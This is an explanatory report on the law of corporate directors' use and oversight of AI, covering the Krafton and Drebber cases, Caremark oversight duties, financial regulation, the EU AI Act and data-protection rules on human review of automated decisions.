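Krafton followed most of this over the next month. It took control of the studio's Steam account, so the studio could not release the game. It posted a message on the studio's websites falsely telling fans that the founders were considering an invitation to lead the new game. On 27 June another executive wrote that it might be easier "to just do a takeover", and Kim answered, "Set a date." Krafton dismissed all three on 1 July. The only reason it gave was that they intended to release the game too early.

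### What the Delaware court decided

Krafton dropped that reason during the lawsuit and instead said that the founders had secretly gone into semi-retirement and that all three had copied huge numbers of company files.

Will rejected both reasons for the dismissals. The founders had stepped back, and Cleveland was spending about four hours a week on a possible *Subnautica* film. But Krafton had known this for months, and its finance staff had processed the accompanying pay cuts. Copying the files was wrong, but the three had done it to protect the studio's work during a takeover, kept the files confidential and returned them. Neither was an "intentional act of dishonesty" under the contract, so Krafton had broken it by dismissing the three and taking control.

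On 16 March 2026 Will gave Gill his job back, with authority over the launch, and ordered Krafton to restore his access to Steam. The earnout period grew by 258 days, the time he had been out of office, to 15 September 2026, and the sellers could extend it by another six months. Will did not reinstate the founders, because restoring Gill was enough to restore the sellers' control. None of the three got their board seats back. Krafton, as the studio's only shareholder, could choose its directors, but it could not use the board to block the launch.

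The court left damages for a second stage, which never took place. According to a Korean news report by 문 (2026), *크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의*, Krafton announced on 1 July 2026 that the parties had settled, but did not disclose the terms. Wilson, in *Krafton settles Subnautica 2 lawsuit*, reports that Gill stepped down again as part of the deal and that the game's developers will get larger bonuses.

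### What Krafton does not establish

Gioino (2026) writes in the *Fortune* article *A gaming CEO asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying a $250 million bonus* that the judge said executives are expected to exercise independent human judgment and not to outsource good-faith decisions to AI. Will's opinion contains no such statement. Its most pointed comment on AI is that Kim consulted a chatbot "to contrive a corporate 'takeover' strategy", which criticises what he was trying to do.

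The court had no reason to discuss directors' duties to their own company. The sellers sued Krafton, not Kim, bringing two claims for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty of good faith that is implied in contracts under Delaware law. Besides, Kim ran a South Korean company, so Korean law would normally govern his duties to it, even though Delaware law governed the sale.

In the law firm memorandum *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger agree that the decision sets no new legal standard for using AI. They think it matters because the court used the ChatGPT exchanges as evidence that Krafton's stated reasons for the dismissals were a pretext. Kim admitted deleting some of the chats, and a company may have to disclose any that survive. The memorandum is wrong that Krafton's legal team gave Kim the warning about lawsuits.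 The message came from Park, who ran corporate development.

"Outsourcing" also describes Kim's conduct poorly, because he had decided what he wanted before he opened ChatGPT. Its first answer was discouraging and turned out to be right, but he disregarded it, just as he had disregarded Park. He then got a plan for doing what he already wanted. The bad judgment was his own, and the result would have been the same if a consultant had written the plan.

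If Krafton had been a Delaware company and a shareholder had sued Kim over the cost of the affair, Kim could not have used the protection for directors who rely on others, because ChatGPT's plan did not come from a person. But the shareholder could not have won just by pointing to the broken contract, since directors may sometimes reasonably decide that breaking a contract is cheaper than keeping it. The best evidence against Kim would have been Park's message, which would have shown that Kim knew the dismissals would probably gain the company nothing. The message would have been just as damaging if Kim had never used ChatGPT.

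### WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber

The third decision is Australian. In *WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber* (2026), two director-shareholders used ChatGPT to plan the removal of another, and the court found they had acted oppressively.

The oppression remedy in section 232 of the Corporations Act lets a court step in if someone runs a company's affairs in a way that is oppressive or unfairly prejudicial to one or more of its members. The court can make any order it thinks appropriate, and often orders one side to buy the other's shares. The usual victim is a minority shareholder in a small company whose former partners have shut them out of the business and its income.

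The test is whether the treatment was unfair, so it makes little difference whether the directors' plan came from ChatGPT or a solicitor. A finding of unfair treatment is also different from a finding that the directors breached their duty of care, which concerns how carefully they acted for the company. *Drebber* therefore shows that directors can lose a case after following a plan made with ChatGPT, but not that using ChatGPT was itself a breach of duty.

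### Why there is no liability case yet

In *Krafton*, the court attributed the plan to the people who used it. None of the defences the court considered blamed ChatGPT, and such a defence seems unlikely to have worked. This is consistent with earlier cases about automated contracts, in which courts viewed AI as a tool.

However, Kim used the tool to get a result he wanted. A harder case is a well-meaning director who trusts an AI summary or forecast that turns out to be wrong. The only guidance these cases offer on that is Justice Lee's remarks, which were made without facts to apply them to. Nobody knows yet how much checking a court would expect from such a director, or whether it would be more forgiving of an error that was hard to spot.

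The lack of cases does not mean that directors have used AI safely. Lawsuits against directors are slow. The first events at Star took place in 2018, ASIC sued in 2022, and judgment came in 2026. At that pace, a court might not rule until 2033 on a bad decision that a board made with AI in 2025. Many disputes settle first, as the second stage of *Krafton* did. Others may never start, because shareholders can't complain about a chatbot summary they don't know about, and Deloitte found that even the people who organise board meetings often don't know.

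## What must a board supervise when AI systems run parts of the business?

Directors do not have to check an AI system's work every day, but they must make sure that somebody controls it and that its failures are reported to them, and they must act on those reports. A director who carries out these duties carelessly may be liable in Australia or Britain. In Delaware, shareholders normally have to prove bad faith.

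In *Krafton* and *Drebber*, businesspeople typed questions into a chatbot themselves. But a bank may use software to screen payments for money laundering, a retailer to set prices, and an employer to sort staff complaints into serious and trivial ones. Directors see almost none of these decisions. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that, by the middle of May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on a claim that a board failed to oversee AI. The law therefore has to come from other cases, including ones about companies that made ice cream and aeroplanes.

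### Delaware's oversight duty

Caremark, a health care company, paid about $250 million after a criminal investigation into payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Its shareholders said the directors should have known about the payments. In 1996 Chancellor Allen approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, but he said that a board must try in good faith to set up a system that brings legal problems to its attention. He called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes that remark as still accurate.

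*Stone v Ritter* (2006) is the closest of these cases to AI screening. AmSouth, a bank, paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff had failed to report suspicious transactions. The Delaware Supreme Court said that directors are liable if they "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. Either way, they must have known that they were not doing their job. AmSouth's directors won even though the bank's reporting system had failed, because the system was reasonable and nobody had shown them any red flags.

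Blue Bell Creameries had no such system for food safety. Its ice cream caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people, and in *Marchand v Barnhill* (2019) the Supreme Court let a claim against its directors go ahead. According to the law firm Troutman, the shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for food safety, that the board had no schedule for discussing it, and that managers presented only favourable information. The managers reported on operations but chose whether to mention food safety. An article on JD Supra quotes the court's view that *Caremark* "would be a chimera" if such reporting were enough for an issue that was "essential and mission critical".

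Corporate officers also owe a duty of oversight. The Court of Chancery confirmed this in January 2023, when it considered a claim that David Fairhurst, the head of human resources at McDonald's, had consciously ignored red flags about sexual harassment (Millard, Frank and colleagues, *Court of Chancery Declines to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Derivative Claims*). The court dismissed the whole lawsuit five weeks later (Simpson Thacher, *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds*, 2023), but its ruling on officers remains. A compliance chief who runs a screening system probably owes this duty, and will usually learn of the system's faults long before the board does.

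### Why Boeing's directors lost once and won once

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders sued the directors, and the Delaware Court of Chancery let the main claim proceed in *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). At that stage a court assumes that the alleged facts are true. According to the allegations, board-level safety reporting began only in April 2019, after the second crash. The chief executive had first added safety figures to his monthly report the month before, and they included workers' injuries and lost workdays. The board's minutes from November 2018 to March 2019 recorded no discussion of grounding the aircraft, although a director later told newspapers that the board had considered it. The case settled for $237.5 million, paid to the company, and Boeing agreed to reform its safety oversight.

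In January 2024 a panel blew off another Boeing aircraft at 15,000 feet because workers had removed four bolts and not put them back. Shareholders sued again, but this time the same judge dismissed the claim. By then the board discussed safety at every meeting, and its safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The shareholders took 95 pages of alleged red flags from the board's own reports. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, replied that using the reports this way risked turning good reporting into "evidence of disloyalty".

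Under Zurn's strict test, a red flag is a warning that reached the directors, showed a clear need to act because the company was breaking the law or heading for serious harm, and resembled what later went wrong. The board had received reports that workers were still wrongly certifying manufacturing steps, and that two years of effort had not produced meaningful improvement. Zurn did not count this as a red flag, because managers were working on the problem. She also separated legal risks from ordinary business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce, which directors have far more freedom in handling. An AI system that charges customers more than the advertised price creates a legal risk, while one that prices roses too low creates a business risk.

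Other judges have been less strict. Yim, Cohen and colleagues contrast the Boeing decision with *Brewer v Turner* (2025), a case about Regions Bank, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*. The court in *Brewer* accepted that several weaker warnings could together amount to a red flag. It also let the claim proceed because the board had apparently allowed an illegal practice to continue for a year and a half while it planned how to replace the revenue.

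Most claims fail before trial, partly because shareholders suing on the company's behalf must usually show that so many directors face a substantial likelihood of liability that the board can't decide impartially whether to sue. This requirement doesn't apply if the company itself brings the claim. Mondaq reports that this happened after Teligent's bankruptcy, and a claim that the board had no compliance system survived. An $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers reached trial in July 2025 but settled on the second day. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, it may have been the first such claim against a public company director to reach trial. The Blue Bell trial finished in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) said the directors would very probably win, even after days of testimony about their poor reporting system.

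### In Australia and Britain, carelessness is enough

Suppose a retailer's directors approve an AI pricing system. Every quarter they see a slide about it with the words "performing well", and they never ask what that means. For a year the system charges loyal customers more than the advertised price, and a regulator fines the company.

The directors would probably win in Delaware. The slide was a feeble attempt at oversight, but the courts there see "a vast difference" between a flawed effort and a conscious disregard of duty. In Australia, ASIC would only have to prove that a reasonable director in their position would have asked more questions. It could point out that overcharging was a foreseeable fault in a pricing system, and that one question about customer complaints might have revealed it. A British court would apply much the same test under section 174, but normally only the company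 or its liquidator could claim damages.

Directors can still win under the lower standard, as Star's non-executives did, especially if they chose a competent manager, set sensible limits and had no reason to suspect a problem.

### When software selects the warnings

Older office software sped up reporting, but people still decided what to report. AI systems now look for suspicious payments, watch for cyberattacks and filter employees' complaints, so they influence which problems people see. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the longer paper *From Red Flags to Black Boxes*, Matera (2026) considers how this affects the *Caremark* duty.

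Matera argues that the legal test stays the same when AI systems run parts of the business. Directors must still act in good faith, but they need not understand a model's mathematics or guarantee that it works. If the model fails to flag a fraud, they cannot have consciously ignored a warning, because there was none.

The evidence a board needs to show good faith changes when software selects the contents of its reports. A board could once point to the reports it had received and what it did about them. Now it also needs to show that somebody tested the software, that somebody reviews it periodically, and that there is a process for reporting its failures to the directors. Minutes of a substantive discussion would help. A board that buys a monitoring system and never discusses it again could appear to have abdicated its responsibility.

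Matera describes another type of red flag, a sign that the monitoring itself has broken down. Suppose a payments company doubles its business in a year while the number of alerts stays the same, and the police keep asking about customers the system never flagged. The directors know that the system may be missing many suspicious payments, even though they don't know of a particular one. If they do nothing, a court might infer that they preferred not to find out.

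Matera cites *Stone* for the idea that directors become liable by failing to respond to repeated violations, which is odd because the directors in that case won. *Marchand* supports the argument better. Blue Bell's managers were free to leave food safety out of their reports to the board. Similarly, if a supplier decides how suspicious something must be before a screening system raises an alert, and nobody at the company has considered that threshold, the board has never decided what it must be told. A board that approved a rule for reporting serious cases is in a much better position, even if the software sometimes applies the rule wrongly.

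### Would a court infer bad faith from a failed tool?

Usually it would not, which limits what Matera's argument can achieve in practice. A board with an AI monitoring system has done more than Blue Bell's board did. If the system fails silently, the directors have received no warning that they could have ignored.

Even signs that a monitor is broken are weak evidence under Zurn's test. Fewer alerts may mean less fraud, and a slide about models becoming less accurate over time describes a general risk. If the managers add that they are retraining the model, the board can say that it was following a known problem, as Boeing's board did with the false certifications. Directors with an AI monitor may therefore be safer from lawsuits than directors without one, even though they know no more about what goes wrong.

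This objection seems right for most failures, but it is much weaker if the directors knew about the fault and chose to leave it unfixed. Suppose a test shows that the screening system misses a third of known money-laundering patterns. A repair would cost $5 million and delay payments, so the board postpones it until after the annual results. The board's own decision to put profit before compliance would then be evidence of bad faith, much as in the Regions Bank case, and a shareholder wouldn't need to infer bad faith from the tool's failure.

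The second Boeing decision should reassure directors who worry that asking for more reports will give shareholders more to sue over. The judge refused to treat a large volume of reporting as proof of guilt. Wachtell Lipton (2026) likewise told its clients that a documented effort in good faith remains a strong defence.

### What lawsuits by outsiders tell a board

Few courts have ruled on directors and AI, so *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026) looks at cases in which outsiders sued companies. The courts in those cases examined how the company had designed and controlled the system, what risks it had considered and what it had left the software to do, rather than whether the AI had behaved wrongly.

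Some of the cases concern false information. Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake, but an American court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case over ChatGPT's output. Petrin infers from such cases that courts accept some errors as inevitable and consider what the company did to reduce them and warn users. Other cases concern dangerous products, such as *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025), in which a court let parents pursue a claim that a chatbot had led to their child's suicide, reasoning that the companies had created a foreseeable risk.

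Suppliers of decision-making software can also face legal claims. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a job applicant said that hiring software had discriminated against him. The court let his claim against the software's supplier proceed because employers had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to the software. Petrin notes that the court did not object to the delegation itself, but that the ruling rested on discrimination law and may not apply more widely.

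Petrin argues that managers can learn from these cases what they must supervise. Before launching a system, they should consider economic, physical and mental harm, and afterwards they should check for bias and privacy breaches as well as technical errors. Directors can also learn about harms from lawsuits. After a US jury found Meta and YouTube liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms that had harmed a user, John Coates, a Harvard law professor, asked what the companies' boards would do with that fact. Directors can say that they did not foresee a new kind of harm, but they can hardly say so once a jury has found it.

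In Delaware, directors' liability is less closely tied to the company's than this suggests. A company can lose a lawsuit because it was careless, but its directors are liable for poor oversight only if they acted in bad faith. A verdict against Meta is a clear warning to Meta's board, but for a retailer with a customer service chatbot it probably shows only a general risk, which Zurn would not call a red flag.

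Petrin's approach fits Australia better. In *ASIC v Cassimatis* (2016), the two directors of Storm Financial breached their own duty of care by running the company in a way that led it to give unsuitable advice to vulnerable investors. Under Australian law, directors can be careless by exposing their company to a foreseeable breach of the law. A series of lawsuits over similar AI systems would make such a breach easier to foresee.

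Courts still look for individual fault, but Petrin expects that the law may eventually hold companies responsible without it and judge managers, if at all, by the systems and controls they maintain.

### One million payments and 300 checks

A payments company screens one million payments a month. Its AI system flags 2,000 of them, and staff find that 400 are suspicious. The directors' chart of the alerts shows how staff dealt with the flagged payments but nothing about the other 998,000.

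One director asks about the unflagged payments. The staff pick 300 of them at random, investigate each one thoroughly and find nothing wrong. The managers report that the check found no misses, which is true but much less reassuring than it sounds.

Suppose 1% of the unflagged payments were suspicious. Each payment picked at random would then have a 99% chance of being clean, and the chance that all 300 were clean would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. Any higher rate would make a clean check even less likely, so the 95% upper bound is about 1%, or about 10,000 of the 998,000 payments.

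This is a limit, not an estimate. The system may have missed nothing, but the check cannot rule out that it caught only 400 of about 10,400 suspicious payments, or less than 4%.

A useful shortcut is to divide three by the number of items checked. The table shows what a completely clean random check would prove.

| Unflagged payments checked | Upper bound on the miss rate | Misses still possible |
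|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | about 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 100 |

At ten minutes each, 30,000 checks would take 5,000 hours, so the board should also ask for other kinds of evidence.

Somebody outside the team that runs the system could insert 300 invented payments that follow known money-laundering patterns. If the system flags 270, it catches about 90% of payments that follow those patterns. If it did equally well on real payments, the 400 it caught would imply that it missed about 44. That estimate is far more useful than the 10,000 figure, but it covers only the laundering methods that the testers thought of.

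The staff could also investigate payments that scored just below the alert threshold. They would find misses faster there than in a random sample, but they couldn't apply the miss rate from those payments to all one million payments.

The best evidence may come from outside the company. If the police asked about 40 payments last year and the system had flagged only six of them, the board has good reason to think something is wrong, whatever the random check found. The directors should also see the number of alerts per thousand payments over time, marked with the dates when anyone changed the model or its settings.

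A director who hears only that the check found no misses may honestly be satisfied, and in Delaware that honesty would probably be enough. Doing nothing would be harder to defend once the director learned that 10,000 misses were possible and that the system had passed 34 of the 40 payments the police asked about.

### What the board has to do itself

No court has listed a board's duties in supervising AI, but the cases on delegation and oversight together point to some acts that directors should not leave entirely to managers, and certainly not to the software.

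The board should approve where AI may act and within what limits. It need only discuss programs that could break the law, injure people or lose a serious amount of money. The garden centres' board might let its system change any price by up to 15% a day, but never charge more than the advertised price. The limits should cover the total as well as each decision. The lender's $1 million limit applied to each loan but not to the total lent. The board should also decide who may change the limits, or a supplier's update could change them without anyone at the company noticing.

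One executive should be responsible for each important system, with the authority and budget to test it and switch it off. Otherwise the technology department may assume that compliance is checking the results, while compliance assumes that the supplier is. In *Algorithmic Oversight*, Matera recommends clear managerial responsibility, regular reports to the board and periodic performance reviews. In Delaware, the *McDonald's* ruling gives the responsible executive a personal reason to pass on bad news.

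At least some of the board's reports on an AI system must come from a source independent of that system. A board that judges a screening system by the system's own alerts makes much the same mistake as Barings made with Leeson. Internal auditors or an outside tester could report directly to a board committee. If software filters staff complaints, employees need a way to bypass it, and a person should regularly read a random sample of the complaints it rated trivial.

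Finally, the board has to act on incidents. After the crashes, Boeing introduced reporting rules intended to inform directors of significant safety incidents within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable. A board could adopt a similar rule for AI and define in advance which incidents must be reported, such as any suspected breach of the law or any action outside the approved limits. The directors then have to decide whether the system should keep running, and later check whether any repair worked. Yim and colleagues advise boards to act especially quickly if a violation has lasted a long time, threatens lives or could bring large fines.

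Switching a system off can also do harm. The payments company can't stop screening, because it would catch nothing, and it can't hold up a million payments while staff read them. Its board should therefore approve a fallback in advance, such as simpler fixed rules and a temporary ban on the riskiest transfers. Regulators and data protection law may also require human checks on individual decisions.

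## What human review do regulators and data protection law require?

Regulators hold the board accountable for how the company controls its technology, but they rarely expect directors to review each decision an AI system makes. For some systems, they also require trained staff who can override or stop the system. Data protection law goes furthest because it can require a person to consider a decision about an individual before it takes effect.

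The oversight duty in company law largely lets the board decide how much human review to require. More specific rules apply mainly to financial firms, to uses of AI that the EU classes as high-risk, and to decisions about individuals. None of these rules would prevent the garden centres from letting software set rose prices overnight.

### Rules that make the board answerable

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. It covers risks from information technology, such as a cyberattack or the failure of a supplier's computers. According to Advisera's unofficial copy of *Article 5*, the management body must "define, approve, oversee and be responsible for" the firm's arrangements for managing these risks, and bears ultimate responsibility for them.

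A bank's AI lending system is information technology, so DORA requires the board to oversee the system's security and what happens if it stops working. It does not cover whether the loans were sensible or whether anybody read the applications. *DORA Management Body Requirements* (Few-Wiegratz, 2026) describes the board's tasks under Article 5 as "non-delegable". That is true only in the company law sense, since staff can do nearly all the work if the board approves and supervises it.

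The NIS2 Directive imposes similar duties in sectors such as energy, transport and health, but only for cybersecurity. Each member state must pass its own legislation to put the directive into effect, and some were late in doing so. Article 20, as reproduced in *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*, requires management bodies to approve their companies' security measures and oversee how staff carry them out. Members of these bodies must also take training. DLA Piper (2025) explains that this should give them enough knowledge to identify and assess the risks.

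In Australia, the prudential standard CPS 230 makes the boards of banks, insurers and pension funds ultimately accountable for overseeing operational risk, including risk from suppliers. The standard is binding and took effect in July 2025. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises these firms, lists final targeted amendments to the standard dated 30 April 2026, the same day it wrote to the industry about AI.

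The British senior managers regime makes named people responsible. If a bank breaks a regulatory rule, the regulator can fine or ban the senior manager in charge of that part of the business, but it must prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Executive directors and the board's chair are senior managers, but most other non-executives are not. A conduct rule also requires senior managers to delegate only to an "appropriate person" and to oversee the delegated work effectively. The word "person" raises the same difficulty about software as section 198D does in Australia. The regulator would probably ask which human ran the system and how the senior manager supervised that person.

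South Africa's King V code, published in October 2025, applies to financial years starting in or after January 2026. It recommends that governing bodies oversee their organisations' technology, including AI. The code is voluntary, but companies listed in Johannesburg must report how they apply it. A court may also use it as evidence of what a careful director would do.

### What financial supervisors expect of AI

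APRA (2026) based its letter on a review of selected large banks, insurers and pension funds in late 2025. It found that boards were keen on the benefits of AI, but many still lacked the technical knowledge to challenge managers about the risks. Boards also relied too much on suppliers' presentations and summaries, without examining matters such as unpredictable model behaviour.

At a minimum, APRA expects directors to understand AI well enough to set its direction and provide "effective challenge". They should also oversee a strategy with defined triggers for acting when a system does not work as expected. In an attachment for executives, APRA asks for "human involvement for high-risk decisions", but it does not define which decisions are high-risk or how much a human must do. A bank could therefore meet the literal wording by having a clerk click "approve", but this probably would not satisfy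 APRA.

The letter's legal force is limited. When APRA announced it, the regulator said it was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage". In the letter, APRA threatens enforcement against firms that fail to control AI risks, but any enforcement would have to rest on existing law. Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues (2026), in *APRA's AI letter*, argue that the expectations go materially beyond the wording of CPS 230 and two related standards. If they are right, a bank could fall short of the letter's expectations without breaching a standard, but the letter would make it harder for the bank to argue that it did not know what good risk management involved. ASIC published its own open letter on 8 May 2026, which, according to Sparke Helmore's *APRA's call to action on AI governance*, echoes APRA's view that governance is struggling to keep pace.

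In their 2011 guidance on models, American bank supervisors defined "effective challenge" as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them corrected. These people need competence, an incentive to object, and enough influence to be heard. A junior analyst who fully understands a credit model cannot provide effective challenge if the only person who reads her report is a manager whose bonus depends on launching the model.

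Supervisors elsewhere have mostly used guidance too:

- The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has expected banks with approved internal models to have a board-approved framework for model risk since May 2024. It also expects a named senior manager to be accountable and somebody independent to validate the models.
- Hong Kong's securities regulator told firms in November 2024 to have a person check a language model's output for accuracy before passing it to the user in high-risk uses, such as investment advice. Its banking regulator had asked banks three months earlier to keep a human involved while customer-facing generative AI was new.
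- The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines in November 2025 under which boards and senior managers would oversee AI risk, with controls proportionate to the risk of each use.

Hong Kong's rule on investment advice specifies what the human reviewer checks and when, while most of the other guidance calls for suitable oversight and leaves the details to the firm.

### The human overseer in the EU's AI Act

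The AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems more strictly than others. These include systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, select job applicants or decide whether to end somebody's work contract. They do not include systems that recommend buying a rival company or assess loans to companies, although a system that assesses loans to sole traders would be high-risk.

Article 14 is mainly a rule for providers, the firms that develop these systems or put them on the market. As the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out, they must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can, as appropriate and proportionate:

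- understand what it can and cannot do, monitor it and notice when it behaves strangely
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces
- intervene or bring it safely to a halt, for example with a stop button

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers, the companies that use high-risk AI systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The European Commission's *Article 26* page shows that they must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and notify the provider and the authorities. A financial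 firm can meet the general monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in EU financial law.

Neither article requires a person to approve every output. Under the AI Act, a bank could let its credit system decide most applications alone while two trained people watch it for odd patterns. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

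The articles do not mention directors either. The board of a small lender might appoint one of its own members as the overseer, but most boards will appoint employees and will then have to check that they really have the authority the Act requires. A reviewer probably lacks that authority if they need the sales director's permission to stop a system that brings in half the company's customers.

Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers. The provider has to make it possible for reviewers to be aware of the bias, for instance through warnings and screen design. But the deployer sets the reviewers' targets. If it expects 200 decisions a day from each reviewer, a warning on the screen is unlikely to make much difference.

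### The dates that now apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit, recruitment and the management of workers, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Many older guides to the Act give the previous starting date of August 2026.

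The high-risk rules cover a system that was already on the market or in use before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that installed a credit system in 2026 could therefore still be using it in 2030 without the overseer that Article 26 requires, provided it made no significant changes to the design. This gives companies a reason to postpone improvements, although data protection law would apply to the system throughout.

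The July regulation also weakened companies' duty, already in force, to ensure that their staff have sufficient knowledge of AI. Companies must now take measures to support the development of that knowledge instead.

Companies cannot avoid the high-risk rules by adding a human to the process. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* explains that, under the European Commission's proposed guidance, human involvement does not change a system's purpose and so does not affect its classification. The guidance is not final, according to the disclaimer in the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026).

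### Decisions about individuals

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a ban in principle. Because the ban covers only solely automated decisions, involving a human can take a decision outside it. A company can also make a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if legislation authorises it, or if the person has explicitly agreed. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

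Having a nominal human reviewer does not exempt a decision from Article 22 of the GDPR. Under guidelines from the European data protection authorities, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

Breaking Article 22 can lead to large fines. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest penalty under European privacy law according to *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Drivers whose ratings stayed low could lose their accounts permanently. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned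 events between 2018 and 2022. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the process.

Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair as saying that a human should have reviewed the decisions first. Uber has stopped the practice but has appealed, and no court has yet confirmed the authority's reading of the law.

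If that reading is right, the payments company from the previous section has a problem if its software freezes a customer's account as soon as it flags a payment and staff don't look at the case until the next day. However thorough their review, the customer has already been without money for a night. A company that wants to act within seconds may have to rely on one of the exceptions, or hold only the flagged payment while a person decides whether to freeze the account.

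### SCHUFA and the score that counted as the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores consumers on how likely they are to repay. A bank refused a loan to a person known in court as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and explained in general terms how it calculated scores, but it kept the weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and the bank made the decision.

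In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU rejected this argument. It held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22.

The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's ability to pay, as Noerr's *ECJ judgment on SCHUFA score* explains. It also reasoned that, on a narrower reading, SCHUFA would escape Article 22 because it had only prepared the decision. The bank might escape too, because one of its employees had formally made the decision. In any case, the bank could not explain the score to OQ because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* shows that the Court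 wanted to prevent this gap and relied on a finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

Under the judgment, a firm that sells scores may be making automated decisions even though it never meets the people concerned. A company that buys scores cannot assume that a decision counts as human because an employee signed it. The Court did not say how often a lender must follow a score to draw on it "strongly". Almost always following it is enough, but a lender that departs from the score in a third of cases has a much better argument that its decisions are not automated.

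### Britain's test of meaningful human involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Companies may now generally let software alone make significant decisions about people if they provide safeguards, which include telling the person, offering human intervention and providing a way to contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion.

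The new law also defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the part of the Data Protection Act that covers law enforcement, now has the same wording.

In the draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, says the reviewer should consider the relevant data, understand the system's logic and limitations, and have the authority to change the result. The review has to happen for every decision, before the company applies it to the person. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checked had no human involvement. So although the random sample of 300 payments in the previous section is useful evidence for a board, it would not count as human review of the other 997,700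 unflagged payments.

The ICO also says that designing or building a system does not count as involvement in its later decisions, so a company cannot always claim that it made its decisions in advance by adopting a tool. The guidance treats fixed rules differently. If a shop decides which payment cards to accept, a machine that rejects the others is only applying the shop's decision. But if a lettings platform's software weighs a person's rental history and behaviour to judge how risky they are, the software makes the decision. Similarly, a credit manager who writes firm lending rules makes the decisions that the software applies, while one who lets an AI agent assess each borrower by its own method leaves the decisions to the agent.

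In one example from the guidance, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late several times, and the HR manager reviews the data and decides whether to issue a warning. This counts as a human decision even though all the evidence came from the system, so adequate human involvement can be modest.

Many employers do less than this. The ICO studied more than 30 employers that used automated tools in recruitment and found that they often relied on the tools alone, without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*.

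The ICO's criteria are not binding law. The ICO's consultation on the draft guidance closed on 29 May 2026, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still listed the final guidance as forthcoming. British courts do not have to follow *SCHUFA* either, because the Court of Justice decided it after Britain left the EU, but they may take it into account.

### A board that always agrees

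Suppose an AI system recommends 40 new sites to the garden centres' board over three years, and the directors accept all 40. Under the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, the system arguably chose the sites and the board only confirmed them. The ICO's test supports the same conclusion, because directors who have authority to reject a site but never consider doing so are not meaningfully involved.

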